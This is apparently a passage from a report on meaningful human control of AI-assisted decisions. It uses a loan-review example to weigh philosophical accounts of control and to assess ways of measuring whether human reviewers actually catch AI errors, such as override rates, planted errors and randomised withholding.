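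Even if Frankfurt is right, his argument is about blame and does not show that a working override is unnecessary. Whether A was responsible for the other 380 decisions matters little to the 20 applicants she fails to protect on an ordinary day. The argument also does not show that a working override is sufficient. Frankfurt denies that responsibility requires alternatives, but it could still require something else that C lacks.

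Frankfurt was not asking about Black's control, but Black's position is also relevant. Black watches, does nothing and gets the result he wants, much like officer D on a day without errors, with the software in Jones's place. It would be odd to say that Black had no control just because he never had to act. But he has it only because he can tell what Jones is about to do and would step in if necessary. C has the same override as D but would never use it. An unused override therefore supports a claim of control only if there is separate reason to think that the reviewer would have used it when necessary.

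### Responsiveness to reasons

Fischer and his colleague Mark Ravizza developed a theory of "guidance control", which Jones has and a hypnotised person lacks. As a first approximation, they say that people have guidance control of an action if it comes from their own "reasons-responsive mechanism" (Fischer and Ravizza, 2012, *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a 1998 book). "Mechanism" here means little more than the way the person came to act. To apply the theory, one holds that way of deciding fixed, changes the reasons and asks whether the person would respond.

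This handles the problem of agreement well. If the software had counted a one-off bonus as regular salary and D had checked in the same way, she would have noticed the error and rejected the proposal. She therefore controlled her approvals on the day without errors, even though she changed nothing. With the same error in the file, C would still have approved if he had deferred as before. B might have rejected it, but only by luck.

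The full theory is more exact. As Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set it out, the mechanism must be "moderately" responsive, which involves two conditions:

- It must be regularly receptive to reasons. There have to be possible situations in which the person, deciding in the same way, would recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise, and these situations have to form an understandable pattern.
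- It must be at least weakly reactive to reasons. There has to be at least one possible situation in which the person would recognise such a reason and act on it.

Todd and Tognazzini illustrate the pattern with someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket. If she would recognise that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is too much, something is wrong with how she decides. A credit officer who rejects loans of eight times the applicant's income but approves loans of nine times would be equally puzzling.

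The second condition, weak reactivity, is very lenient. C fails it because, in the example, he would approve anything, but a real person like C would probably reject a €10 million mortgage for a student. That one rejection would satisfy the condition. If he also understood the files well enough to be receptive, he would have guidance control over the 20 ordinary errors he lets through each day.

This result is plausible if the question is whether he deserves blame, since he could see the errors and didn't bother to act, but it is a poor one for a lender that relies on him to catch them. Fischer and Ravizza were writing about moral responsibility, and a test of whether a reviewer protects applicants has to be stricter.

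The mechanism must also be the person's own, which excludes hypnosis and secret manipulation. People make it their own partly by seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly react to them for those choices. An interface that covertly steered officers towards approval might fail this condition even if they remained sensitive to some errors.

### Tracking and tracing

In an AI-assisted decision, part of the "way of deciding" is outside the reviewer's mind. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) therefore applies Fischer and Ravizza's theory to the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures. It proposes two necessary conditions.

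The tracking condition requires the system to be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices stand between a person and the final effect. The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Roughly, on that theory, a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false, and would still have believed it in other situations where it was true.

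Their example of a failure is a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It classified the pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Its correct answers therefore did not show that it was tracking the animals, just as 400 correct approvals do not show that C is tracking the applicants' finances. The system has to follow both the facts and the reasons people have for acting on them, so that its behaviour would change if either changed in a way that matters morally.

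Under the tracing condition, what the system does must be traceable to at least one person who designs it or works with it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one satisfies the condition. A lender could easily have the same problem if its data scientists know that the model handles bonuses badly, but the credit officers who sign the decisions have never heard of this flaw.

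Tracing can also lead back to an earlier time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car, but she is responsible for an accident she causes because she chose to drink when she knew she would drive. C's approvals today may be automatic, but perhaps he decided last spring to stop checking, or his manager set a target that made checking impossible. An investigator who looked only at the moment of approval would miss either decision.

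Tracking gives the expected result for the four officers, since the lender's system responds properly to the relevant reasons only when D is the reviewer. But the condition applies to the whole system, and something other than the reviewer may make it responsive. If the lender bought software that never made a mistake, the system might track the right reasons even with C as the reviewer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. They say a system can be under meaningful human control without always tracking its operator's reasons, if it sufficiently tracks those of designers, legislators or other people along the chain.

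That position is sensible for someone designing a system, but it doesn't address whether a particular reviewer made a decision. The lender might show that its own rules governed a refusal, and that a responsible person understood the software, without showing that the officer who signed the refusal contributed anything to it.

### Attempts to make the conditions usable

Neither condition specifies what an engineer should build. In one early attempt to do so, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange reasons on a scale from proximal to distal. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) illustrates the scale with a car that may turn right because the driver intends to leave the motorway, because she wants to get home, or because she wants to be rested for work the next day. The system should respond to both proximal and distal reasons. A lender could make a similar list, from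 the officer's wish to settle one file to the legislature's aim of preventing unaffordable debt. The list makes conflicts easier to see, but the lender still has to decide which reason takes priority when an officer's wish to clear her queue conflicts with the law.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate the two conditions into four properties that developers can work towards. In the lender's case, they might look like this:

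- The lender specifies the morally significant situations in which the system may operate. It might include salaried applicants and exclude people who have just lost their jobs.
- The people and the software have compatible representations of the task. If the software counts bonuses as income and the officer doesn't, the lender has a problem before anyone reviews a file.
- The responsibility a person carries matches their ability and authority to control the system. The lender could not hold A responsible for wrong loans that she tried to stop.
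- Explicit links connect what the software does with the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

They use automated hiring as one example. Software scores recorded job interviews from the candidates' facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a passing score, and the software automatically lists the candidates who reach it. Neither the employer nor the candidates learn how the software calculated the scores. The employer has real influence, because a lower passing score would let more people through. But it is hard to see how the employer could tell whether a particular candidate failed for a good reason.

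The four properties make a more useful checklist than the original conditions, and the third is close to something an investigator could examine. But they do not supply thresholds, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues themselves ask how to define the relevant human in a given situation. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024), which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven co-wrote, still calls the precise meaning of such control an open question.

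### Whose reasons count

Veluwenkamp argues that "reasons" is ambiguous in the tracking condition. It could mean motivating reasons, which are the considerations on which someone acts, or normative reasons, which are the facts that count in favour of an action. Someone who wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. A loan officer may want to refuse an application because she dislikes the applicant's neighbourhood. Software that reliably carried out that wish would track her motivating reasons.

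Later work on tracking has mostly treated reasons as intentions, plans and similar states of mind. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because the theories of responsibility on which the tracking condition is based are about normative reasons. An addict acts on a strong motivating reason, the desire for the drug, but lacks the capacity to respond to the good reasons for stopping.

The correction seems to give the wrong result for a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that she satisfies both of their conditions, since the weapon does what she wants for her own (bad) reasons. If tracking requires good reasons, her weapon apparently fails the tracking condition, although she seems to be fully in control of it.

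Veluwenkamp's main objection is that tracking cannot identify who is responsible if all normative reasons are agent-neutral, as some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold. On these theories, a reason for one person is equally a reason for anyone in the same circumstances. If a loan would ruin the applicant, that fact is a reason against it for the officer, the credit manager and the programmer alike, and a system that responds to it tracks the reasons of all three.

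Veluwenkamp considers three replies. A defender could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but that means rejecting a large family of moral theories. The defender could return to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but would then lose the support of the theories of responsibility. The third reply, which Veluwenkamp prefers, is to use tracking only to establish whether the system responds to the right reasons and facts, and to determine responsibility by tracing alone.

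This seems the best of the three. It helps with the case of the commander, who remains responsible under tracing whatever we conclude about her weapon. It also suits the lender's case, where deciding whether the system responded to the applicant's real finances requires different evidence from deciding who must answer for the refusal. But it does not settle which reasons are the right ones.

In the example of the four officers, the lender's own rules determine which proposals are wrong. Choosing the lender's reasons over everyone else's makes error sensitivity measurable. If the rules discriminate against applicants from one district, D will enforce the discrimination very reliably. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would reply that control is necessary for a good system but does not guarantee one. An applicant could reasonably insist on a different standard, such as the law, and D might then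 score much lower.

### How wide a range of cases

Error sensitivity also depends on which errors one imagines. Todd and Tognazzini's counterexample to Fischer and Ravizza shows why this matters. Tony slaps people to amuse a friend. He can recognise anyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably not yours. Because his way of deciding responds to reasons across a wide range of cases, their theory implies that he is responsible for slapping you, even though he could not recognise your pain as a reason to stop. If this strange pattern instead disqualifies him, he is not responsible for slapping anyone else either, which also seems wrong.

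One possible repair is to assume that a person who can recognise one reason of a given type can recognise all reasons of that type. Todd and Tognazzini find this attractive but point out that the problem returns if Tony cannot recognise a whole type of reason, such as reasons involving pain. They conclude that an adequate theory must at least require that he can recognise the reason actually present.

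Reviewers probably have blind spots of this kind. Suppose 15 of the day's 20 wrong proposals involve bonuses and the other five confuse two people with the same name. An officer who catches all the bonus errors and none of the mix-ups has a catch rate of 75%, which may look respectable. But for an applicant whom the software has confused with a bankrupt namesake, the relevant range consists of mix-ups, where the catch rate is zero, so she can learn very little from the average over all errors.

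A narrow range, by contrast, makes the test too strict. If the test is only whether the officer would have caught this exact error in this exact file, every error she missed would prove a lack of control, even though very good reviewers miss some errors. A reasonable compromise is to group errors by type, test each type separately and set a threshold in advance that depends on the stakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven likewise expect the required responsiveness to vary with the context, and think a care robot should respond more readily to a user's distress than a commercial robot should.

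A single approval doesn't show what the reviewer would have done with a different proposal. Experiments that give reviewers deliberately wrong proposals can estimate how often they catch each type of error, but only if someone has first decided what counts as wrong. No experiment can settle that, because it is a choice between the lender's rules, the law and perhaps other standards.

Even good experiments yield only a probability for an individual file. If an officer catches 90% of wrongly counted bonuses, she would probably have caught one in a particular application, but she may have checked that file less carefully than usual, for example because it was late on a Friday.

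## Measuring whether the reviewer would have decided differently

Suppose a credit officer approves a refusal after seeing the software's proposal. Whether the proposal influenced her depends on what she would have decided about the same file without it, which nobody can observe. Giving her the file again a week later does not solve the problem, because she may remember it or be more careful that day.

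Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, write D_i(1) for the decision on file i with the AI's recommendation and D_i(0) for the decision without it. AI influence on that file is the difference between the two, which cannot be observed because only one of them happens. Error sensitivity has the same problem, because if the software's proposal was right, nobody saw how the officer would have responded to a wrong one.

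Rates over many decisions are measurable. Suppose a lender hides the proposal on a random half of 4,000 files, and the officer refuses 30% of applicants when she sees proposals and 26% when she doesn't. The two halves should be similar apart from chance, so the proposals seem to have raised her refusal rate by about four percentage points, with a margin of error of about three. This comparison doesn't identify which applicants would otherwise have got a loan. The four points are also a net figure, since the proposals could have turned 5% of the files from grants into refusals and 1% from refusals into grants.

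### Override rates

The override rate is the easiest measure to obtain, because a lender can usually calculate it from existing logs. But very different reviewers can have the same rate. Suppose officers E and F each review 400 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. E overrides 12 proposals, 11 of which are wrong. F also overrides 12, but picks them at random.

| | Officer E | Officer F (on average) |
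|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong proposals caught | 11 of 20 | 0.6 of 20 |
| Catch rate | 55% | 3% |
| Sound proposals overturned | 1 | 11.4 |
| Error sensitivity | About 55 points | 0 |
| Applicants who get a wrong decision | 10 | 30.8 |

Without review, 20 applicants would get a wrong decision. E reduces that number to 10 and F raises it to about 30, but a manager who sees only the override rate cannot distinguish E from F.

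If the number of wrong proposals is known, the override rate sets an upper limit on the catch rate. When 20 of 400 proposals are wrong, an officer who overrides 12 proposals catches at most 60% of the errors, and one who overrides two catches at most 10%. An evaluator can therefore use a low override rate to prove that a reviewer misses most errors, but cannot prove from any override rate that she catches them.

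Researchers often use similar measures. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often they changed their answer after seeing its advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither figure shows whether people were right to follow the AI.

### Recording the reviewer's verdict first

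A lender can learn more if the officer enters her own decision before the software shows its proposal. Twenty of the 22 experiments used this kind of procedure. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, participants judged whether a loan applicant was creditworthy using eleven features, such as income and credit history. They first decided without any help from the AI.

The informative files are those where the officer and the software disagree. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's reliance on an AI as the probability that they choose its recommendation when it differs from their own:

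Reliance = Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ own verdict)

Officer C would have decided all 400 files correctly by himself, but he approves whatever the software recommends. He disagrees with it on the 20 files it gets wrong and gives way every time, so his reliance is 100%. Officer D disagrees with it on the same 20 files but keeps her own verdict each time, so her reliance is zero.

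High reliance can be appropriate, because the software may be right and the officer wrong. Ten of the 22 experiments followed an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, which measures this case and the reverse separately. "Relative AI reliance" is how often the officer switches to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the software was right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often she keeps her answer when she was right at first and the software was wrong. A good reviewer scores well on both. C's relative self-reliance is zero and D's is 100%. Their relative AI reliance is undefined because neither made a mistake that the software could correct.

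The main problem is that the procedure changes what it measures. An officer who has to commit to an answer first must read the file, so even C might notice errors that he would normally let through. That makes the procedure a promising safeguard against anchoring, but the results describe ordinary work only if the lender uses it every day. The officer may also stick to her first answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which would make AI influence seem smaller than it usually is. Or she may enter a careless first answer because she knows she can revise it, which would make AI influence seem larger. With 72 seconds per file, a lender would probably have to limit the procedure to a random sample.

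### Withholding the proposal at random

Researchers can avoid asking anyone for two verdicts on the same case by hiding the AI's output in randomly chosen cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues analyse a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. Kosuke Imai and others presented the trial in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) as the first real-world field experiment of its type.

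When an arrested person first appears in court there, a judge decides whether to release them on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate their risk of missing a court date, of committing a new crime and of committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers gave the judge the scores and recommendation in a random half of 1,891 cases.

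The judge's decision matched the software's recommendation in 69.9% of cases decided without it and 75.5% of cases decided with it, an increase of 5.6 percentage points with a standard error of 2.0. Most of the agreement in the cases with scores would probably have occurred anyway, so the 75.5% rate does not measure how often the judge followed the software.

Measuring whether the decisions improved is harder. If the judge demands bail, nobody learns how the person would have behaved after release without it. A lender has the same difficulty, because applicants it refuses never get a chance to repay. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

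Randomisation offers a way around it. The judge can make two kinds of error: releasing someone who then commits a crime, which is observable, and demanding bail from someone who would not have committed one, which isn't. The share of unnecessary bail decisions can be rewritten as

Pr(bail, would not offend) = Pr(would not offend) − Pr(released, does not offend)

The first term on the right is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same, apart from chance, in cases with and without the scores. It therefore cancels when one subtracts one group's error rate from the other's. The researchers can estimate how much the scores changed the judge's error rate without knowing the error rate itself. (This requires that the scores affect people only through the judge's decision. If the judge told an arrested person about a high score, that might change the person's behaviour directly.)

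Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate for any of the three risks. They also found that the judge's overrides were not necessarily correct. The results come from interim data, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final findings.

The trial is good evidence that the judge was not rubber-stamping, since about a quarter of the decisions went against a recommendation the judge had seen. It is weaker evidence about error sensitivity, because the judge could have disagreed often but in the wrong cases. Still, always following the scoring system would have been worse, because it would have led to unnecessary bail more often than the judge's decisions did.

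Random withholding has its own weaknesses. A judge who sees the scores in half the cases may learn roughly how the formula works and apply it in the other half, which would hide some of the formula's influence. A credit officer may take more care when the proposal is missing because she knows she must decide alone. When researchers cannrun an experiment, they can sometimes use existing randomness. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes how Angelova and colleagues studied overrides by using the random assignment of cases to judges and by training software to predict the judges' own decisions.

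### Planted errors

The lender can measure the officer's catch rate directly by putting deliberately wrong proposals among the real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones she rejects. If she approves one, the lender must stop it before it takes effect, or a real applicant will suffer from the test.

Suppose the lender plants three errors a day for 20 working days and the officer catches 42 of the 60. Her measured catch rate is 70%, but her true rate could be higher or lower. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 57% to 80%. The lender can be fairly confident that she catches more than half of such errors. If the lender requires 75%, it can't yet tell whether she meets the requirement. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many planted errors.

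The uncertainty grows when the lender tests each type of error separately. Suppose 15 of the 60 planted errors were mix-ups between people with the same name, and the officer caught three of them (20%). The interval for that catch rate runs from about 7% to 45%, which is wide but still shows a serious weakness.

To calculate error sensitivity from the catch rate, the lender also has to measure how often she rejects sound proposals. If she rejects 4% of them, her error sensitivity is 66 points.

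Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which overseers look for cues that something has gone wrong. An officer may miss an error because she overlooks the cue or because the file does not contain it. A planted error should therefore come with the same cues as a real one. If real files often lack payslips, the test will be too easy when the lender adds a false income figure and includes a payslip that contradicts it.

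Catch rates can be very low even among experts. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. Those reviewers were not checking an AI's proposal, but the result is a reason not to assume that a qualified reader will find a document's flaws.

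### Reviewers who guess which errors are planted

If an officer recognises some planted errors as tests and rejects all of those, her measured catch rate will be too high. Let g be the share she recognises and c her catch rate for the rest. Then

Measured catch rate = g + (1 − g) × c

If she recognises a third of the planted errors as tests and catches all of those, a measured rate of 70% means she catches only 55% of the others. Even if she recognises none, knowing that the lender runs tests may make her check every file more carefully. This is good for applicants, but the result is then weak evidence of how many errors she catches in months without tests. She may also start to reject sound proposals that look odd, in case they are tests.

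Airports have long dealt with these problems. Many use threat image projection, which inserts prerecorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into the images of passengers' baggage. The software records whether the security screener notices the threat. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these threats to take extra training and pass a test before they resume work.

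For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 such images from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%. The screeners judged 34% of the images unrealistic in at least one respect. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a threat where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

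Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. By a rough calculation, if screeners caught every unrealistic image because they recognized it as artificial, their overall rate of 88% means they caught about 82% of the realistic ones. The rate for real weapons could be lower still, since attackers try to hide them well.

The hit rate seems more reliable for comparing screeners, because those who do better on projected images also do better in a certification test. A lender could likewise be more confident about which of two officers catches more errors than about either officer's exact catch rate.

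People miss more targets when targets are rare, and airports project fake threats onto X-ray images partly to make threats less rare. This probably improves detection, but the measured catch rate then applies only while the projection continues. Three planted errors a day would hardly change the catch rate of an officer who already sees 20 real ones. But if the software makes one error in 10,000 proposals, nearly every error she sees will be planted, and her catch rate without planted errors may be much lower.

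The best source of realistic planted errors is probably the lender's record of past mistakes, with the details changed. That record leaves out errors nobody has discovered yet, which may be the hardest to catch.

### Responsibility as a share of uncertainty

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure that does not require anyone to know which proposals were wrong. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

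H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero. Let Y be the software's proposal, X the reviewer's decision and Z the action that takes effect. In its simple form, the reviewer's share of responsibility is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows the proposal. If the reviewer's decision always takes effect, Z is the same as X, and the formula becomes

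Resp = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Suppose the software proposes 200 grants and 200 refusals. C always approves, so the proposal determines every outcome and his share is zero. Officer A's share is also zero, because nobody carries out her rejections. Both results seem right.

The results for E and F are less satisfactory. If each overrides six grants and six refusals, H(X) is one bit and H(X | Y) is about 0.19 bits, so each has a share of 19%, although E catches 11 errors and F catches almost none. The formula does not depend on which proposals were wrong, so it has the same weakness as the override rate. The share is 100% for an officer who ignores the software and tosses a coin, and zero for D on a day without errors.

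Douer and Meyer intended their measure to capture causal contribution, not good judgement. It gives designers the average over many future decisions that they need, whereas Chockler and Halpern's 1/(N + 1) applies to one known set of actions after the event. Douer and Meyer also suggest using their measure to assess meaningful human control, on the premise that such control requires some causal responsibility. If so, a score near zero is a warning sign, especially if the software is making errors, but a high score is only weak evidence of meaningful control.

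The measure also needs a stable process. If the lender updates its software mid-month, the figures combine results from two systems. Estimating the probabilities also requires enough decisions, which is difficult when overrides are rare.

Douer and Meyer model a weapon operator who uses the system's advice as well as possible. Once the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share falls below 20%. If one ignores time pressure, the result is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only abort it. A rational operator with full authority may therefore contribute very little, simply because the system is better.

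### Experts who received wrong advice

Medical researchers have run experiments that resemble planted-error tests. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a well-known example in detail, the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

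| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures give a rough lower limit for error sensitivity. Inexperienced readers rejected about 20% of the right suggestions and corrected about 20% of the wrong ones, so their lower limit is close to zero. For very experienced readers, it is about 28 percentage points. The true values may be higher, because a reader could reject a wrong suggestion and still choose another wrong category.

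The study was a simulation with an error rate of 30%, so the figures may not apply to a hospital with a better system. They also compare right suggestions with wrong ones rather than with no suggestion, and some readers might have made the same mistakes alone.

That last problem affects a common way of counting automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of breast imaging, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But a doctor who would have given the same wrong answer without the AI has failed to catch the AI's error but has not necessarily deferred to it. Telling the two apart requires a comparison with answers given without the AI.

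*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without an AI that marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false marks unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. This suggests that experience can protect against false alarms, although there were few readers, and an unchanged total could include changes in both directions that cancelled out.

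Language models add another complication because they can generate arguments for a wrong answer. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

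Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, against 73.3% for those given some flawed advice. The adjusted difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval of 8.3 to 19.7. The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, against 76.1% for the second. These averages appear to cover all six cases. If both groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the drop on the three cases with flawed advice was about twice the average drop, or roughly 29 points for the leading diagnosis.

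Consulting the model was voluntary, and about 70% of the participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians were free to ignore the advice, but it still misled many of them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* suggests in its discussion of recent trials that training may help doctors get more out of good advice. But 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from bad advice.

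In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most cases the adviser was a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. Some models had a record of right answers and others a record of wrong ones.

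When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the helpful model persuaded them 38% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 48%. In an experiment that compared language models with human advisers, participants followed the models 83% of the time and the humans 65%.

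The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions. In a preliminary test, people got only 47% right, although each question had two possible answers. A credit officer should know more about loans than these participants knew about physics. But she probably gets less feedback than they did, because a bad loan may take years to fail and a wrongly refused applicant goes away. Planted errors could supply this feedback if the lender soon tells her which ones she missed.

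### When deferring would have been better

A reviewer can have low error sensitivity without having trusted the AI too much. In a laboratory test of their measure, Douer and Meyer (2019, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*) asked 60 students to sort items into intact and defective ones by the length of a rectangle. For half the students, the lengths of intact and defective items overlapped so much that even the best unaided judgement would have been right only about 69% of the time. In one part of the experiment, these students had help from a system that was right 87% of the time.

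These students' share of responsibility would have been 12% if they had used the system ideally, but it was 46% because they kept relying on their own weak judgement. Even with the system's help, they were worse at telling defective items from intact ones than the system was alone, so they would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy its answer.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) report something similar among physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 participants had a median score of 76% with access to a language model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model, GPT-4, scored 16 points higher on its own than the physicians who worked without it. On these written cases, the average physician could have scored higher by deferring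 to the model than by using it as one source among several. This situation is probably more common now, since newer models are much stronger.

Guo and colleagues show that such results can lead to contradictory diagnoses. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, the person seems to rely on the AI too little. Yet in several experiments the largest losses came from accepting the AI's wrong recommendations, which suggests too much reliance.

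Suppose an officer and the software disagree about 100 files, and the software is right about 80 of them. If she cannot tell which 80, her best policy is to follow it every time, which gives 80 right decisions. If she follows it on 60 files chosen at random, she can expect 56 right decisions (48 where she follows it and eight where she doesn't). She would accept 12 wrong proposals instead of 20, but she would also reject 32 right ones.

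Guo and colleagues therefore distinguish between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too seldom and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. The officer could recover 24 right decisions simply by deferring. To gain the remaining 20, she would have to learn to recognise the software's errors.

If she defers every time, her error sensitivity falls to zero while applicants get better decisions on average. A lender might reasonably prefer that. But it could no longer present her approval as a safeguard for the 20 applicants whom the software gets wrong, and it would need another way to find them.

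## Comprehension definitions: what the reviewer must understand

A credit officer who disagrees with the software about 100 files needs some way to tell which of its proposals to trust. Under the comprehension test, she does this by understanding the reasons for the decision and its likely effects. But "the reasons" for refusing a loan could mean the facts that justify the refusal or the calculation that led the software to propose it, and an officer may know one without the other.

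### Four things to understand

Suppose a nurse who earns €2,600 a month applies for a €9,000 loan to buy a car. The lender's rules forbid loans to anyone who spends more than 40% of their income on housing. The nurse moved in March and paid two rents that month, €780 for her old flat and €800 for the new one. The software wrongly treats both rents as permanent, so it puts her housing costs at 61% of her income instead of 31% and proposes a refusal.

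Four officers could each understand a different part of this:

- One understands the software in general. She helped to test it and knows that it often misjudges people who have just moved, but she hasn't opened the nurse's file.
- Another understands the proposal. He has read "housing costs 61% of income" on the screen, but he doesn't know where the figure came from or how often such figures are wrong.
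- A colleague of theirs understands the case. He has read the bank statements and the nurse's letter, so he knows that she pays one rent and needs the car for night shifts. He has no idea why the software proposed a refusal.
- An officer who used to handle complaints understands the effects. She knows that approving a refusal also lowers the applicant's credit card limit, but she knows nothing about this applicant or the software.

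Only the officer who read the bank statements can see that the refusal is wrong, and he does not need to understand the software to see it. The officer who tested the software would probably find the error if she opened the file, because she would know where to look. The officer who read the screen may be worse off than if he had read nothing, because he now has a reason for the refusal that seems sufficient.

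Rules and theories often cover only some of the four things a reviewer must understand. The British regulator's draft guidance mentions training in the system's logic and limitations, which is about the software in general. The Geneva text on autonomous weapons concentrates on effects. The philosophers' tracing condition requires someone to understand the system's abilities and its effects, but doesn't require that person to have seen the case.

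### How much understanding is enough

The most demanding standard is a full explanation, where the reviewer can follow every step from the application to the proposal. An officer could do this with a paper scorecard that adds up ten numbers. But software that reads bank statements probably relies on a neural network with millions or billions of adjustable values, and even its developers could not explain step by step why it treated the old rent as permanent. Under this standard, nobody would control any decision that involves such software. The standard is also stricter than the one we apply to people, since nobody would expect an account of what happened in a senior colleague's brain if he had proposed refusing the nurse.

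A lower standard requires the reviewer to understand enough to spot an error. In the nurse's case, the reviewer needs to know one fact (the old rent ended in March) and one rule (the 40% limit). This makes the comprehension test similar to error sensitivity, except that a reviewer may understand enough to spot an error and still fail to use that understanding, as officer C does. The knowledge required also depends on the type of error, since an officer who understands rents may know nothing about forged payslips.

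The reviewer might instead have to understand enough to defend the decision in her own words. She should be able to give the applicant a reason that she herself accepts, and answer a question about it. Courts have faced a related problem in deciding what company directors must know before they sign.

A reviewer may be able to defend a decision without being able to spot an error in it. The officer who read only the screen could easily defend the decision to refuse the nurse, because the limit is 40% and the figure is 61%. An experienced officer may notice that a payslip looks forged but struggle to explain why.

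The right standard therefore depends on what the lender wants from its reviewer. A reviewer who is there to catch mistakes only needs to be able to recognise them, but one who also has to answer to applicants needs to be able to defend her decisions. A full explanation seems unnecessary for either job, though the people who build or buy the software should probably get as close to one as they can.

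### Four ways to test it

Asking officers whether they understand a proposal is easy but unreliable, since the officer who read only the screen would probably say yes. The table gives four better methods.

| Method | Example question | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output on a new case | "Another nurse earns €2,600 and pays one rent of €1,100. What will the software propose?" | The software in general |
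| Saying what would reverse the output | "What is the smallest change to her housing costs that would turn this refusal into a grant?" | The proposal |
| Explaining the decision back | "How would you tell this applicant, in your own words, why we are refusing her?" | The case, and the ability to defend the decision |
| Pausing the task | "Your screen is off. How many rents does she pay now? What happens to her credit card if you approve?" | The case and the effects |

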